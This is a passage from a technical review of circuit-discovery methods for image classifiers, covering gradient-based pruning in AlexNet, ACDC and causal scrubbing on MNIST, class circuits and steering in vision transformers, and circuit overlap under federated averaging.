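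They then used ActGrad to extract circuits for all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version fine-tuned to have fewer large weights, keeping half of the kernels was enough to hold every filter's correlation with its original activations above 0.99. Results for smaller circuits varied widely. Some filters still worked with 0.1% of their kernels, but at that size 81% of the circuits no longer had any unbroken path from the image to the filter, compared with 6% of circuits that kept 1% of the kernels.

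The scores also tend to differ in size between layers. In circuits that kept 10% of the kernels overall, nearly all the first-layer kernels remained, but only 35–60% did when Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer. Rescaling helped some filters and harmed others. It also changes which parts belong to the circuit, so comparing circuits that use different scaling is risky.

### Terriers and metal cylinders

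Hamblin and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responds to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Like the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, it responds to seemingly unrelated things. The terriers and cylinders may share a visual pattern that people overlook, or two separate calculations may end at the same unit. If they share a pattern, a circuit found with terriers should also preserve the response to cylinders.

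Hamblin and colleagues scored the kernels once on image patches of terriers and once on patches of cylinders, and extracted circuits with between 50% and 0.5% of the kernels. Each circuit preserved the unit's response to the images used to extract it even when the circuit was small, but its response to the other images departed from the original at much larger circuit sizes. The two circuits used the same first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, they randomly split a mix of terrier and cylinder patches into two halves and extracted a circuit from each. These two circuits overlapped heavily in every layer, and each worked equally well on both halves.

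The control rules out the possibility that any two sets of images would give different circuits, which makes the result convincing. A second unit, which responds to monkey faces and written text, split the same way. The shared first layer is less informative, since circuits from this method may keep nearly all first-layer kernels anyway. The experiment used the fine-tuned AlexNet, whose training penalised large weights and pushed whole kernels toward zero, so separate routes may be harder to find in an ordinary network.

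For class circuits, this is evidence that two labels can share a channel and still use largely different connections leading into it.

### From features to whole categories

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each ImageNet label. They scored each connection by multiplying the activation it carries by the gradient of the label's output, then averaging the product over images they chose. Four images per category were enough for a stable ranking. They then removed connections, starting with the lowest-scoring, first in the fully connected layers and then in the convolutional ones, until performance fell below a threshold.

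To measure performance, Andrade and Konkle run the full network and replace only the chosen label's score with the circuit's. Circuit substitution accuracy (CSA) is the resulting accuracy on the label's images minus the false-positive rate, the same subtraction that gave the constant "cat" circuit a score of 0 in the first section. They also add one fitted constant to each circuit's score, because pruning can shift all the scores up or down.

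On new images, the circuits' CSA averaged 47.5%, which is 90.9% of the unpruned network's 52.3%. Their sparsity averaged 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Andrade and Konkle don't define "sparsity". Hamblin and colleagues use it for the share of kernels kept, but it more often means the share removed, so the average circuit keeps either about 45% or about 55% of the network.

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) report much smaller circuits for the same 1,000 labels. The median circuit needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned CSA. Performance rose at first as they removed connections. At its peak, the median circuit had 188% of the unpruned CSA with 13.3% of the connections left. These figures shouldn't be combined with the 45.3% and 90.9%, which come from a different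 stopping rule.

The circuit is impressively small at 5.0% of the connections, but it doesn't classify images by itself, because the other 999 scores still come from the full network. If a terrier circuit gives a moderately high score to a photograph of a truck, the full network's "truck" score will usually still be higher. Much of the circuit's ability to reject trucks therefore comes from connections not counted in the 5.0%.

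### What a score above the baseline means

A circuit with 188% of the baseline CSA is not a faithful copy of how the full model recognises the category, because it recognises many images that the full model gets wrong. For example, if the full model's CSA for a label is 50%, the circuit's is 94%. The circuit must then label at least 94% of the target images correctly, so it disagrees with the full model on more than 40% of them.

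The circuit may not be a better classifier either. CSA gives equal weight to the two rates, although ImageNet has 999 images of other labels for every image of a given label. The table shows what could happen in a test with 50 terriers and 49,950 other images if someone removed no connections and only added a constant to every "terrier" score.

| | Terriers labelled "terrier" | Others labelled "terrier" | CSA | Precision |
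|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 25 of 50 | 25 of 49,950 | 49.9% | 50% |
| Score plus a constant | 48 of 50 | 1,000 of 49,950 | 94.0% | 4.6% |

In this invented example, CSA reaches 188% of the baseline without any pruning. Pruning could raise the score in the same way, especially if it removes negative contributions first. Andrade and Konkle may have done this, since they describe their scores as contributions, mention no absolute value, and remove the lowest first. A connection that lowers the "terrier" score would then be among the first removed. It would help to fit the same constant for the unpruned network and use the result as the baseline.

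To explain the peak, Andrade and colleagues hypothesise instead that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes the interference. This could also be true, but we can't tell from the peak alone whether the pruned network recognises the class better or is just more likely to output its label.

A follow-up supports the view that negative connections matter. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, prune positive and negative connections separately to preserve the balance between them. Their circuits keep 6% of the network and are only 2% more accurate than the full network. They also changed how they divide the pruning between layers, so separating the signs may not explain the whole drop from 188% to 2%.

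A circuit that exactly matches the baseline may still not behave like the full model. In the 2025 results, performance climbs to 188% and later falls to 85%, so it must pass through 100% on the way down. At that point the circuit has the same CSA as the full model, but it may succeed on different images. Comparing the circuit's answers with the model's on each image would show whether it does, as would correlating their scores, which Hamblin and colleagues did for single features.

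### How much the category circuits share

The overlap between categories in *Dissecting sparse circuits* ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%. Andrade and Konkle also found some pairs with very different circuits, but most pairs had highly similar ones. Two labels with 99% overlap probably use the same features and differ mainly in the last weights before the output.

In the 2026 circuits, the first layer keeps about 93% of its weights and the sixth layer, which is fully connected, keeps 5.2%. The median connection in the sixth layer belongs to only three of the 1,000 circuits. If each circuit keeps 5.2% of the connections, however, the mean is 52 circuits per connection, so a minority of connections must belong to a great many circuits. Many connections in the later layers belong almost exclusively to circuits for either animate or inanimate categories.

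None of the three AlexNet studies reports the effect of removing a circuit from the full network, so it remains unknown whether the network needs a label's circuit to recognize that label, and whether removing the circuit would mainly affect that label. Small overlaps between circuits don't answer these questions. Li and Subramani (2026) used a related gradient score to find circuits for six tasks in language models. Removing a task's shared components could destroy performance on that task, but removing another task's circuit did about as much damage.

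### Starting from a concept

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, begin with example images of a concept and need no output unit for it. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, scores the link from channel $m$ to channel $n$ in the next layer by

$$|a_m|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert_2}{\partial a_m}$$

and averages it over the images. It picks a fixed number of channels per layer, then sweeps back and forth through the layers, each time choosing the channels with the strongest links to those already selected next door. It stops when the selection no longer changes. With 100 photographs of cars and five channels per layer, it recovered all four channels of the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand in InceptionV1, along with others that respond to cars.

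To test the effect of removing a circuit, Rajaram and colleagues built CatFish, a dataset in which each image combines two ImageNet objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on its 20 classes and looked for a circuit for each object. Disabling the tabby circuit should reduce accuracy on every class that includes a tabby and leave the others intact. This pattern held across concepts, and accuracy on the other classes rose slightly because the network had fewer wrong labels to choose from. Removing random channels, or those with the largest weights, had almost no effect. With the sports-car circuit disabled, the network assigned all the loafer labels about equally often to images of a sports car with a loafer.

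This is better evidence for specificity than any of the AlexNet figures. But CatFish makes the task easier, because its labels reward a network for detecting the two objects separately. Cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 don't divide into parts this way.

Rajaram and colleagues also used a circuit to edit CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When the wrong colour was written over a traffic light, the model identified the light's colour correctly in only 3% of images. Removing a circuit for text, which made up about 6% of the connections in one layer, raised this to 87%. They tried several layers and circuit sizes, so the 87% may be somewhat optimistic if they chose the best setting on the test images. The main limitation they name is that each layer must contribute a preset number of channels, whether or not the concept needs that many.

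Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, look for several circuits in one image. They start from each channel whose activation on the image is in the top 1% across the dataset, set it to zero, and measure how much the activation of each channel in the next layer falls. They link two channels if the fall is unusually large and the channels share enough of the images that activate them most. They then continue forward from the newly linked channels. In a photograph of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

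Removing all the circuits for an image lowered the average logit in ResNet-50 from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing the same number of random channels lowered it to 15.7, and removing channels from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1. The circuits clearly contain influential channels, but the search starts from the most active ones, so a fairer comparison would remove equally active channels. The scores for other labels may also have fallen, in which case the predictions might change less than the logit. In a separate test on the last block of ResNet-50, Kwon and colleagues found that Rajaram and colleagues' gradient-based links gave slightly steeper curves when removed or restored in order of importance, so measuring each channel's effect exactly by zeroing it had no obvious advantage there.

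Their score also discards any link through which one channel suppresses another. This makes sense for a diagram of what a photograph contains, but a circuit for the label "cat" needs such links to rule out other labels.

### What carries over to MNIST and CIFAR-10

The circuits of Hamblin, Andrade, Rajaram, Kwon and their colleagues mostly come from networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels and much larger images than CIFAR-10. The scoring formula and the controls, such as the random split of terriers and cylinders, work for any differentiable network, but the circuit sizes probably don't carry over. Most late connections in a network with 1,000 labels may serve categories other than the one under study, while each label in a ten-label network may need a much larger share of the network. CSA is also stricter on CIFAR-10, since a false-positive rate of 1% means 90 wrong images against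 1,000 real cats, compared with about 500 against 50 on ImageNet.

On MNIST, the scores can also be misleading because they depend on pixel values. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its pixel's value, so if black pixels enter the network as 0, every weight attached to them scores exactly 0. A picture of the surviving first-layer weights then mostly shows where the ink is. Lee and colleagues drew such a picture after scoring a fully connected network on images of a single digit, and it looked like the digit. Scoring on just one image of an 8 also produced an 8. They took this as a sign that the method keeps the connections that matter for classification, but the network was untrained, so it had no circuit for an 8. Scoring an untrained copy of a trained network would show how much of a digit's circuit comes from this effect.

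In a small network, an experimenter can check the gradient estimates. The simple CNN that Csordás and colleagues masked on CIFAR-10 has 43,104 kernels. Removing each one in turn and measuring the "cat" score is slow but feasible, and would show which kernels the gradient ranks wrongly.

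## Testing connections one at a time, beginning with MNIST digits

A gradient only estimates how removing a connection would change the output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a search that measures the effect by running the network again for every connection. They designed it for language models, but it works for any network that can be drawn as a graph, and other researchers have since adapted it to images.

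### How ACDC decides what to keep

ACDC needs pairs of inputs in which one shows the behaviour under study and the other does not, such as an image of an 8 and an image of a 3. It cuts a connection by activation patching, which replaces the connection's value on the 8 with its value on the 3.

Let $G$ be the full model and $H$ the part that remains, with every connection outside $H$ patched. At the start, $H = G$. ACDC begins at the output and works back towards the input. At each node it cuts the incoming connections one at a time and measures how far the output has moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence:

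$$D(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the full model's probability for label $k$ and $q_k$ is the reduced network's. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly, and ACDC averages it over all pairs. If $H'$ is $H$ without the connection, the cut becomes permanent when

$$D(G\,\|\,H') - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Otherwise ACDC restores the connection. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. The rule limits the damage from each cut but not the total. With $\tau = 0.05$, a hundred cuts that each add 0.04 would all pass and together add 4.

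A simple invented example is a network that only has to tell an 8 from a 3. Detector $U$ is 1 if a stroke closes the upper loop on the left, and $L$ is 1 if a stroke closes the lower loop. $T$ is 1 if there is a curve at the top, which both digits have. A neuron $M = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - U - L)$ is 1 if at least one of $U$ and $L$ is 1. The score for "8" is $z = 4M + T - 3$, and the probability of "8" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

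On an 8, all four values are 1, so the score is 2 and the probability is 0.88. On a 3, only $T$ is 1, so the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. With $\tau = 0.05$, ACDC tests the four connections as follows.

| Connection cut | Score for the 8 | Increase in divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ → output | −2 | 1.52 | keep |
| $T$ → output | 2 | 0 | remove |
| $U$ → $M$ | 2 | 0 | remove |
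| $L$ → $M$ | −2 | 1.52 | keep |

The circuit is $L$ → $M$ → output. It reproduces the full model's answer exactly on this pair, but it leaves out $U$, which does the same job as $L$. Because either input is enough for the 8 without the other, ACDC would have kept $U$ instead if it had visited $L$ first. Conmy and colleagues built a small transformer with this kind of OR gate, and ACDC found only one of its two inputs. A gradient score found neither, because $M$ stays at 1 when either input changes slightly.

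Removing connections in sequence has an advantage over scoring every connection in the full model, because ACDC can drop a connection that mattered only in combination with one it has already removed.

### How reliable the search is

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits other researchers had traced by hand. In one of these behaviours, the language model GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in the manual circuit. This agreement is encouraging, although they warn that the manual circuits probably contain mistakes too.

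The results depend heavily on the replacement values. In two tiny transformers that carry out known programs, ACDC recovered the exact circuit with zero ablation but did poorly with patching. On a task about Python code, zero ablation did much worse than patching. At the same threshold, it left 177 connections, compared with 98 for patching, and the larger circuit's output was also further from the full model's. In one task, the results even depended on the order in which ACDC visited a node's inputs.

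As a control, Conmy and colleagues shuffled a trained network's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then searched it for a circuit that reproduced the original network's output. A good method should fail this test because there is no such circuit to find. All the methods did worse than on the trained network, but the learned masks and gradient scores described in earlier sections still made some progress when they used zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

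### Looking for loops in handwritten digits

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) uses patching to look for a circuit that detects closed loops, which appear in 0, 6, 8 and 9. The network is fully connected and classifies all ten MNIST digits. Nainani pairs an image of an 8 with a 3, and a 6 with a 5, because the main visible difference in each pair is a closed loop.

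The search is based on ACDC, but it selects neurons instead of connections and restores information instead of removing it. It runs the network on the 3, copies in one neuron's value from the 8, and measures how far the ten scores still are from those for the 8. In each layer, it keeps a fixed number of neurons that reduce this distance most. In the invented network above, copying either $U$ or $L$ from the 8 would switch $M$ on, so this search would find both. It would have trouble with a neuron that needs two inputs at once, because restoring only one of them would have no effect.

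Nainani compared ordinary training with several methods that encourage sparse or modular networks, including an L1 penalty on the weights. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) assigns each neuron a position in space, penalizes long connections, and sometimes swaps neurons to shorten their connections. The table gives the average distance between the circuit's scores and the full model's, with 95% intervals, and the share of connections in the circuit. The columns for straight lines come from a second search, which includes pairs such as a 4 and a 9.

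| Training | Loops: distance | Loops: share kept | Lines: distance | Lines: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 13.7% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% |
| L1 penalty | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 4.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.4% |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.4% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.6% |

The circuits from modular training are the smallest and closest to their full models. However, the L1 penalty alone gives most of the improvement over ordinary training, and for straight lines BIMT's further reduction in distance is well within the error. The penalty may also make all the scores smaller, which would reduce the distance even if the circuit were no better. The search keeps a fixed number of neurons per layer, so the circuits are probably smaller because training had already removed some of their weights. Nainani also reports a faster search, but for loops it took 94 seconds compared with 95.

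On images of 3s and 8s, the loop circuit was 97.04% accurate in the BIMT network and 96.08% in the network with only the L1 penalty. But these circuits may not detect loops. An 8 also has more ink on its left side than a 3, and a 6 has more at the lower left than a 5, so neurons that respond to ink in those places would pass the same test. A simple check is to remove the circuit and test the network on 0 and 9, which the search didn't use as examples of loops. If the circuit detects loops in general, removing it should impair recognition of 0 and 9 much more than of 1 and 7.

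The straight-line search can also pick out neurons that detect loops. A 4 and a 9 both have a long vertical stroke, and one of the clearest differences between them is the 9's closed loop. If a neuron detects that loop, copying its low value from the 4 into the run on the 9 moves the scores towards those for a 4, so the search would count the neuron as part of the straight-line circuit. Comparing the neurons in the two circuits would show how often this happens.

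### The paired image defines the question

Patching removes only what differs between the two images. In the invented network, $T$ adds 1 to the score for "8", but ACDC removed its connection because the 3 has the same curve at the top. If the paired image were blank, $T$ would be 0 for that image, and cutting the connection would lower the score from 2 to 1. The divergence would increase by 0.067, which is above the threshold, so ACDC would keep the connection. Neither circuit is wrong, because they explain different tasks, distinguishing an 8 from a 3 and distinguishing an 8 from a blank image.

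The same applies to a class circuit for "cat". If each cat image is paired with a dog image, the circuit can omit detectors for fur and four legs, even if the network uses them to rule out trucks. Pairing cats with trucks would bring those detectors back, but the circuit might then omit whatever separates cats from dogs. A circuit that separates cats from all nine other labels needs paired images from all nine. Two circuits for the same label may therefore differ only because the experimenters chose different pairs, which matters when comparing models.

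Images are harder to pair than sentences. An experimenter can change one word of a sentence and leave the rest unchanged, but two images of different digits usually also differ in slant, thickness and position. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of these incidental differences, but not of differences that recur in every pair, like the extra ink on the left of an 8. Even a circuit that passes the test on every pair may fail with other replacement values.

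### An MNIST puzzle solved by hand

A search such as ACDC returns a list of connections, which the researcher must then interpret. In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out what a small convolutional network computes, in response to a public challenge from Stephen Casper. Casper describes the setup in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He labeled every MNIST image 0 or 1 by a secret rule and trained the network on these labels. The network reached about 96% test accuracy, and the challenge was to recover the rule from it.

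The rule compares each image with one picture of a handwritten 1. It adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixels, then assigns label 1 if the total is small or large and label 0 if it is in between. Casper published the picture as a hint but did not explain how the rule used it.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started from the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons, and subtracted one label's output weights from the other's to see how each neuron affects the choice between them. They then plotted the layer's activations along the two directions in which they vary most. The images formed a V, with those labelled 0 at the corner and those labelled 1 along both arms, so the network evidently had two separate ways of assigning label 1.

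To find out what the arms meant, they generated an image that strongly activates each neuron. The neurons pointing along one arm produced shapes like a 1, and those pointing along the other produced something like its photographic negative. The hint image lay at the tip of the first arm, and its negative matched the direction of the second. After some trial and error, they arrived at a measure of similarity between an image $x$ and the hint image $c$:

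$$s = \sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Their rule assigns label 0 when $s$ is in a middle range and label 1 otherwise. It agrees with the network on 96.2% of images. The formula looks different from Casper's, but the two are nearly equivalent. If every pixel of $c$ is either 0 or 1, and those of $x$ are between 0 and 1, then

$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2s$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every image, so the distance falls as the similarity rises. The rules differ only because of grey pixels in the hint image and the exact cut-off values.

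This account also predicts the effects of intervening in the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn identified 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. They first tried zero ablation, which gave almost every image label 1 because the detectors for the negative normally have activations below zero when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero raised them. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its lowest value on any image. For images closer to the negative, removing the 31 detectors reduced performance to chance, while removing the 48 had barely any effect. For images closer to the 1, the reverse was true. This is strong evidence of specificity, because each group matters almost only for the images that the explanation assigns to it.

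They also used causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is correct. The 121 idle neurons can take their values from any image. A detector for the 1 should be inactive on every image that doesn't closely resemble the 1, so its value can come from any other such image, including one with the opposite label. On images that resemble the 1, the value must come from an image with a similar $s$. With all these replacements made at once, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same, as long as the replacement images were within about 1% in similarity.

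Causal scrubbing tests more than ablation because it can expose information that was wrongly left out of the explanation as irrelevant. Conmy and colleagues based ACDC on the same idea, but ACDC tests only whether a connection matters, not what it represents. If its discovery set contained only images resembling the 1, ACDC would probably find the 48 detectors and miss the 31, although both groups produce label 1.

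Casper calls the solution a clear win for this kind of research but regrets giving the hint, because one person used it to find the rule just by experimenting with the network's outputs. The hint also helped Heimersheim and Hobbhahn name the two arms. This makes the result weaker evidence that a rule can be read from weights alone, but it doesn't weaken the intervention tests, which check the mechanism itself. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also explained how the network in Casper's companion puzzle worked, a small transformer that labels pairs of numbers. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover its rule, because the network seemed to fill in labels from nearby examples.

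### Class circuits in vision transformers

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapts ACDC into a method called Vi-CD, which finds class circuits in vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. Attention heads move information between patches, and small fully connected blocks process each patch separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so any component can connect to any later one, and the number of connections grows very quickly with depth. To keep the search feasible, Vi-CD treats all the heads in a layer as a single receiver, though each head still sends its output separately.

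Żukowska and colleagues pair each photograph with a copy in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background, so a zebra on grass becomes just grass. This is much closer to changing one word in a sentence than pairing a zebra with a truck would be. Because the background is in both images, the circuit omits any contribution from it. They want this because they are studying how the model recognises the object, but if the model partly recognises zebras by the grass, the circuit won't show that.

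For each class, Vi-CD uses 128 photographs that the full model labels correctly. It also replaces the KL divergence with the change in the target label's score, so the circuit doesn't have to preserve the other labels' scores. In ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the circuits labelled images of their own class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. They were about a tenth the size of equally accurate circuits from the best gradient method in the comparison.

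A circuit that always outputs "zebra" would also pass this test. Patching offers some protection, because a circuit with no connections gives the full model's output for a photograph without a zebra, which is unlikely to be "zebra". Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits of two classes in CLIP and found that the combined circuit could classify images from both without further training, which would not be possible if each circuit always raised its own label. A false-positive rate for each circuit alone would still be useful.

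Repeated searches for the same class, each with a different sample of photographs, gave circuits with an IoU of 0.6–0.8. Circuits for related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones, such as a corgi and a revolver. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences between repeated searches to redundancy, meaning that the model has several partly overlapping ways to recognise a class. The OR gate shows how this could happen. But the overlap between repeated searches rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 photographs, so some of the disagreement probably comes from having too few images.

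### Steering as a test of the circuit

To test whether circuits can change a model's behaviour, Żukowska and colleagues used CLIP, which written words can mislead, as in the earlier traffic-light test. They looked for a circuit that carries this effect by pairing each photograph that has a word on it with the same photograph without the word. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised activations on the two versions to get a direction $v$. They then subtracted that direction from the component's activation $h$ whenever it was present:

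$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\!\left(0, \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right) v$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this removes the whole component of $h$ along $v$. When images had one large word on them, steering reduced the share that CLIP labelled with that word from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on these images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy on images without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. In the test with text around the border, accuracy on images without text fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

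Żukowska and colleagues chose the steering strength that cut the attack's success by about 90%, so the drop to 2.8% is weaker evidence than the small loss of accuracy or the result of their control. In the control, they steered the same number of connections outside the circuit, and the attack became less successful only once the model's accuracy had fallen badly.

They also steered with class circuits for revolvers, rifles and assault rifles. CLIP had to match ordinary photographs to captions, some of which had dangerous words inserted. Without steering, it retrieved the altered captions at a rate of 11.7%. Steering lowered the rate to between 4.9% and 5.7%, with little or no loss in finding the right captions. Steering random connections also lowered it, to about 9%, so roughly two fifths of the effect doesn't depend on having found the right circuit. The rest of the effect suggests that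 the weapon circuits carry information about weapons. To show that CLIP relies on them to recognise a revolver, researchers would have to cut the revolver circuit and count how many revolvers the model then misses.

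## The same CIFAR-10 class in models trained on different data

Two networks that both recognise cats may use different circuits to do it. This is hard to check when the networks were trained separately, because their channels don't correspond. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, Haseeb and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a small classifier on different CIFAR-10 images, averaged the copies' weights, restarted all ten from the average, and repeated this for 100 rounds. Each channel therefore has a common origin across the copies, so it makes sense to compare their circuits channel by channel.

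### Ten clients and one average

This procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), trains a shared model on data that stay with their owners, the clients. In each round, every client takes the current averaged model, trains it for five passes through its own images and returns the weights. A server then averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} w^{(k)}_t$$

The main network has three convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 256 channels (448 in total), followed by a linear output layer. Haseeb and colleagues also tested a small residual network and ran both networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format as MNIST.

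In the control condition, each client has a random sample of all ten classes. In the other conditions, the clients' shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how even they are. In the usual version of this scheme, the experimenter draws the shares for each class separately. With $N$ clients, the chance that two random images of the same class belong to the same client is then

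$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+N\alpha}$$

For ten clients, this is 25% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 40% at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 70% at $\alpha = 0.05$, compared with about 10% in the control. At $\alpha = 0.05$, one client usually has most of the cats and several have almost none. "Uneven data" below means the $\alpha = 0.05$ setting.

Uneven data lowered the averaged model's accuracy from 68.3% to 43.1%. Averaging may have destroyed the features that the clients learned, or the features may have survived but the output layer no longer uses them properly. Haseeb and colleagues argue that the output layer accounts for at least part of the drop.

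The following explanation of how an output layer could fail in this way is an inference, not one of their results. A client without cat images lowers the "cat" score on all its images, as with the masks that Csordás and colleagues trained without cats. The server gives every client the same weight, however many cat images it has. If the clients' features were identical, the averaged output layer would give the average of their scores. Suppose the one client with cat images raises the "cat" score of a cat photograph by 6, and the other nine each lower it by 1. The average change is $(6-9)/10 = -0.3$, so the score falls even though the only client trained on cats learned to recognise them well.

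### Training with almost every weight at zero

To get small circuits, Haseeb and colleagues borrowed a training method from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron takes input from only a few others, so the circuit for a narrow task is much smaller. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), increasing the sparsity usually makes a model easier to interpret but worse at its task, though making the sparse model larger can offset some of this loss. The method also needs much more computing power than ordinary training, and it is difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

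In the federated version, a client ranks its weights by magnitude during training and sets the smallest to zero. The share of zeros at step $t$ is

$$\rho_t = 0.999 \cdot \min\left(\frac{t}{T/2},\, 1\right)$$

where $T$ is roughly the number of steps in the client's local training. The share therefore rises steadily over the first half and stays at 99.9% for the second. To stop whole filters from disappearing, every filter keeps at least its four largest weights.

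This minimum of four weights per filter probably makes the networks less sparse than the 99.9% target. If the filters are 3×3, as is common, the network has roughly 400,000 weights, and the target would leave about 400. But keeping four weights in each of 448 filters leaves at least 1,792, so the sparsity would be closer to 99.6%. The averaged model is even less sparse, because the ten clients can keep different weights and a weight in the average is nonzero if any client kept it.

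A sparse network also isn't necessarily simpler in every way. The vision-transformer study *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) concludes that pruning makes a network's weights more modular but not its computation. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) treats sparsity as one factor that can change a claim about circuits, and trains models at several sparsity levels to measure its effect. Haseeb and colleagues repeated their main analyses on ordinary dense networks for a similar reason.

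### Binary gates trained on labels

To find a class circuit, Haseeb and colleagues freeze the network and attach a gate value $g$ to each channel. The channel stays if $g$ is positive and becomes zero otherwise, so a gate can't rescale a channel as the gates of Wang and colleagues could. The gradient passes through $\sigma(g)$ by the same straight-through trick that Csordás and colleagues used for weights, but without random draws. The search minimises

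$$L = L_{CE} + 0.01\sum_{l,j}\sigma(g_{l,j})$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on the labels and the sum covers every channel $j$ of every layer $l$.

All gates start at 2.0 and are trained for 300 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1. If a channel has no effect on the cross-entropy, only the penalty moves its gate, by about 0.1 per step, so the channel disappears after roughly 20 steps. The penalty is strong. It starts at $448 \times 0.88 \times 0.01 = 3.9$ across all 448 gates, while guessing at random among ten labels gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

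The masks are trained on labels rather than the full model's outputs, so a circuit can recognise images that the full model gets wrong.

Haseeb and colleagues compare two circuits $A$ and $B$ by calculating the IoU within each layer and averaging over the $n$ layers that have gates:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\text{IoU}(A_l, B_l)$$

Here $A_l$ and $B_l$ are the channels that the two circuits keep in layer $l$. The average weights each layer equally, so the 64 channels of the first layer have as much influence as the 256 of the third. If two circuits each have ten channels per layer and share all ten in the first layer but none in the others, the layer average is 0.33. Pooling the channels of all three layers would give 10 shared out of 50 distinct channels, or 0.20.

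### How much the circuits overlap

Haseeb and colleagues repeatedly searched over the rounds for a circuit for each class, in every client and in the averaged model. The table shows the approximate IoU at which each comparison settled on CIFAR-10. The dense column shows the controls without sparse training.

| Circuits compared | Sparse, even data | Sparse, uneven data | Dense, even → uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
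| Two clients, same class | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.70 → 0.38 |
| Client and averaged model, same class | 0.85 | 0.55 | partly preserved |
| Same client, consecutive rounds | 0.85–0.92 | about 0.90 | about 0.90 in both |

Uneven data make the clients' circuits differ more, with or without sparsity. The dense runs have lower overlap, but density may not be the only cause, because they also used a lower learning rate and 500 search steps instead of 300.

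An IoU of 0.45 is far above chance if the clients' circuits are about as small as those of the averaged model, whose circuits keep 24 to 47 of the 448 channels (5% to 10%). Random circuits of that size would have an IoU of only 0.03 to 0.06. An uneven split of channels between layers could raise the chance level, but even if all of an average circuit's roughly 37 channels were in the first layer, the layer average expected by chance would be only about 0.14.

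The clients' circuits may be larger than this, which would raise the chance level. Two random circuits would each have to keep about 62% of the channels in every layer, or 278 in total, to reach 0.45. The comparison with the averaged model makes circuits that large very unlikely. A circuit with 278 channels and one with 37 can have a pooled IoU of at most 0.13. Their layer-averaged IoU could not exceed about 0.31 even if all 37 channels were in the first layer, and the observed value is 0.55.

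Random variation in the search doesn't explain the drop either. Circuits from consecutive rounds agree at around 0.90 even though the weights differ slightly, so two searches on identical weights would presumably agree at least as well. As with repeated weight masks, though, this stability doesn't show that the circuit is the right one.

It is less clear how the 0.45 relates to recognising cats, because the average covers all ten classes and all pairs of clients, including clients that have seen hardly any images of the class in question. The "cat" circuit of a client without cats is whatever set of channels makes its network output "cat", and there is little reason for it to resemble the circuit of a client with thousands of cats. Separate averages for pairs in which both clients had trained on the class would show whether their networks recognise it differently. Comparing cat circuits with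 ship circuits in the same client would also help, because some of the shared channels may serve every class.

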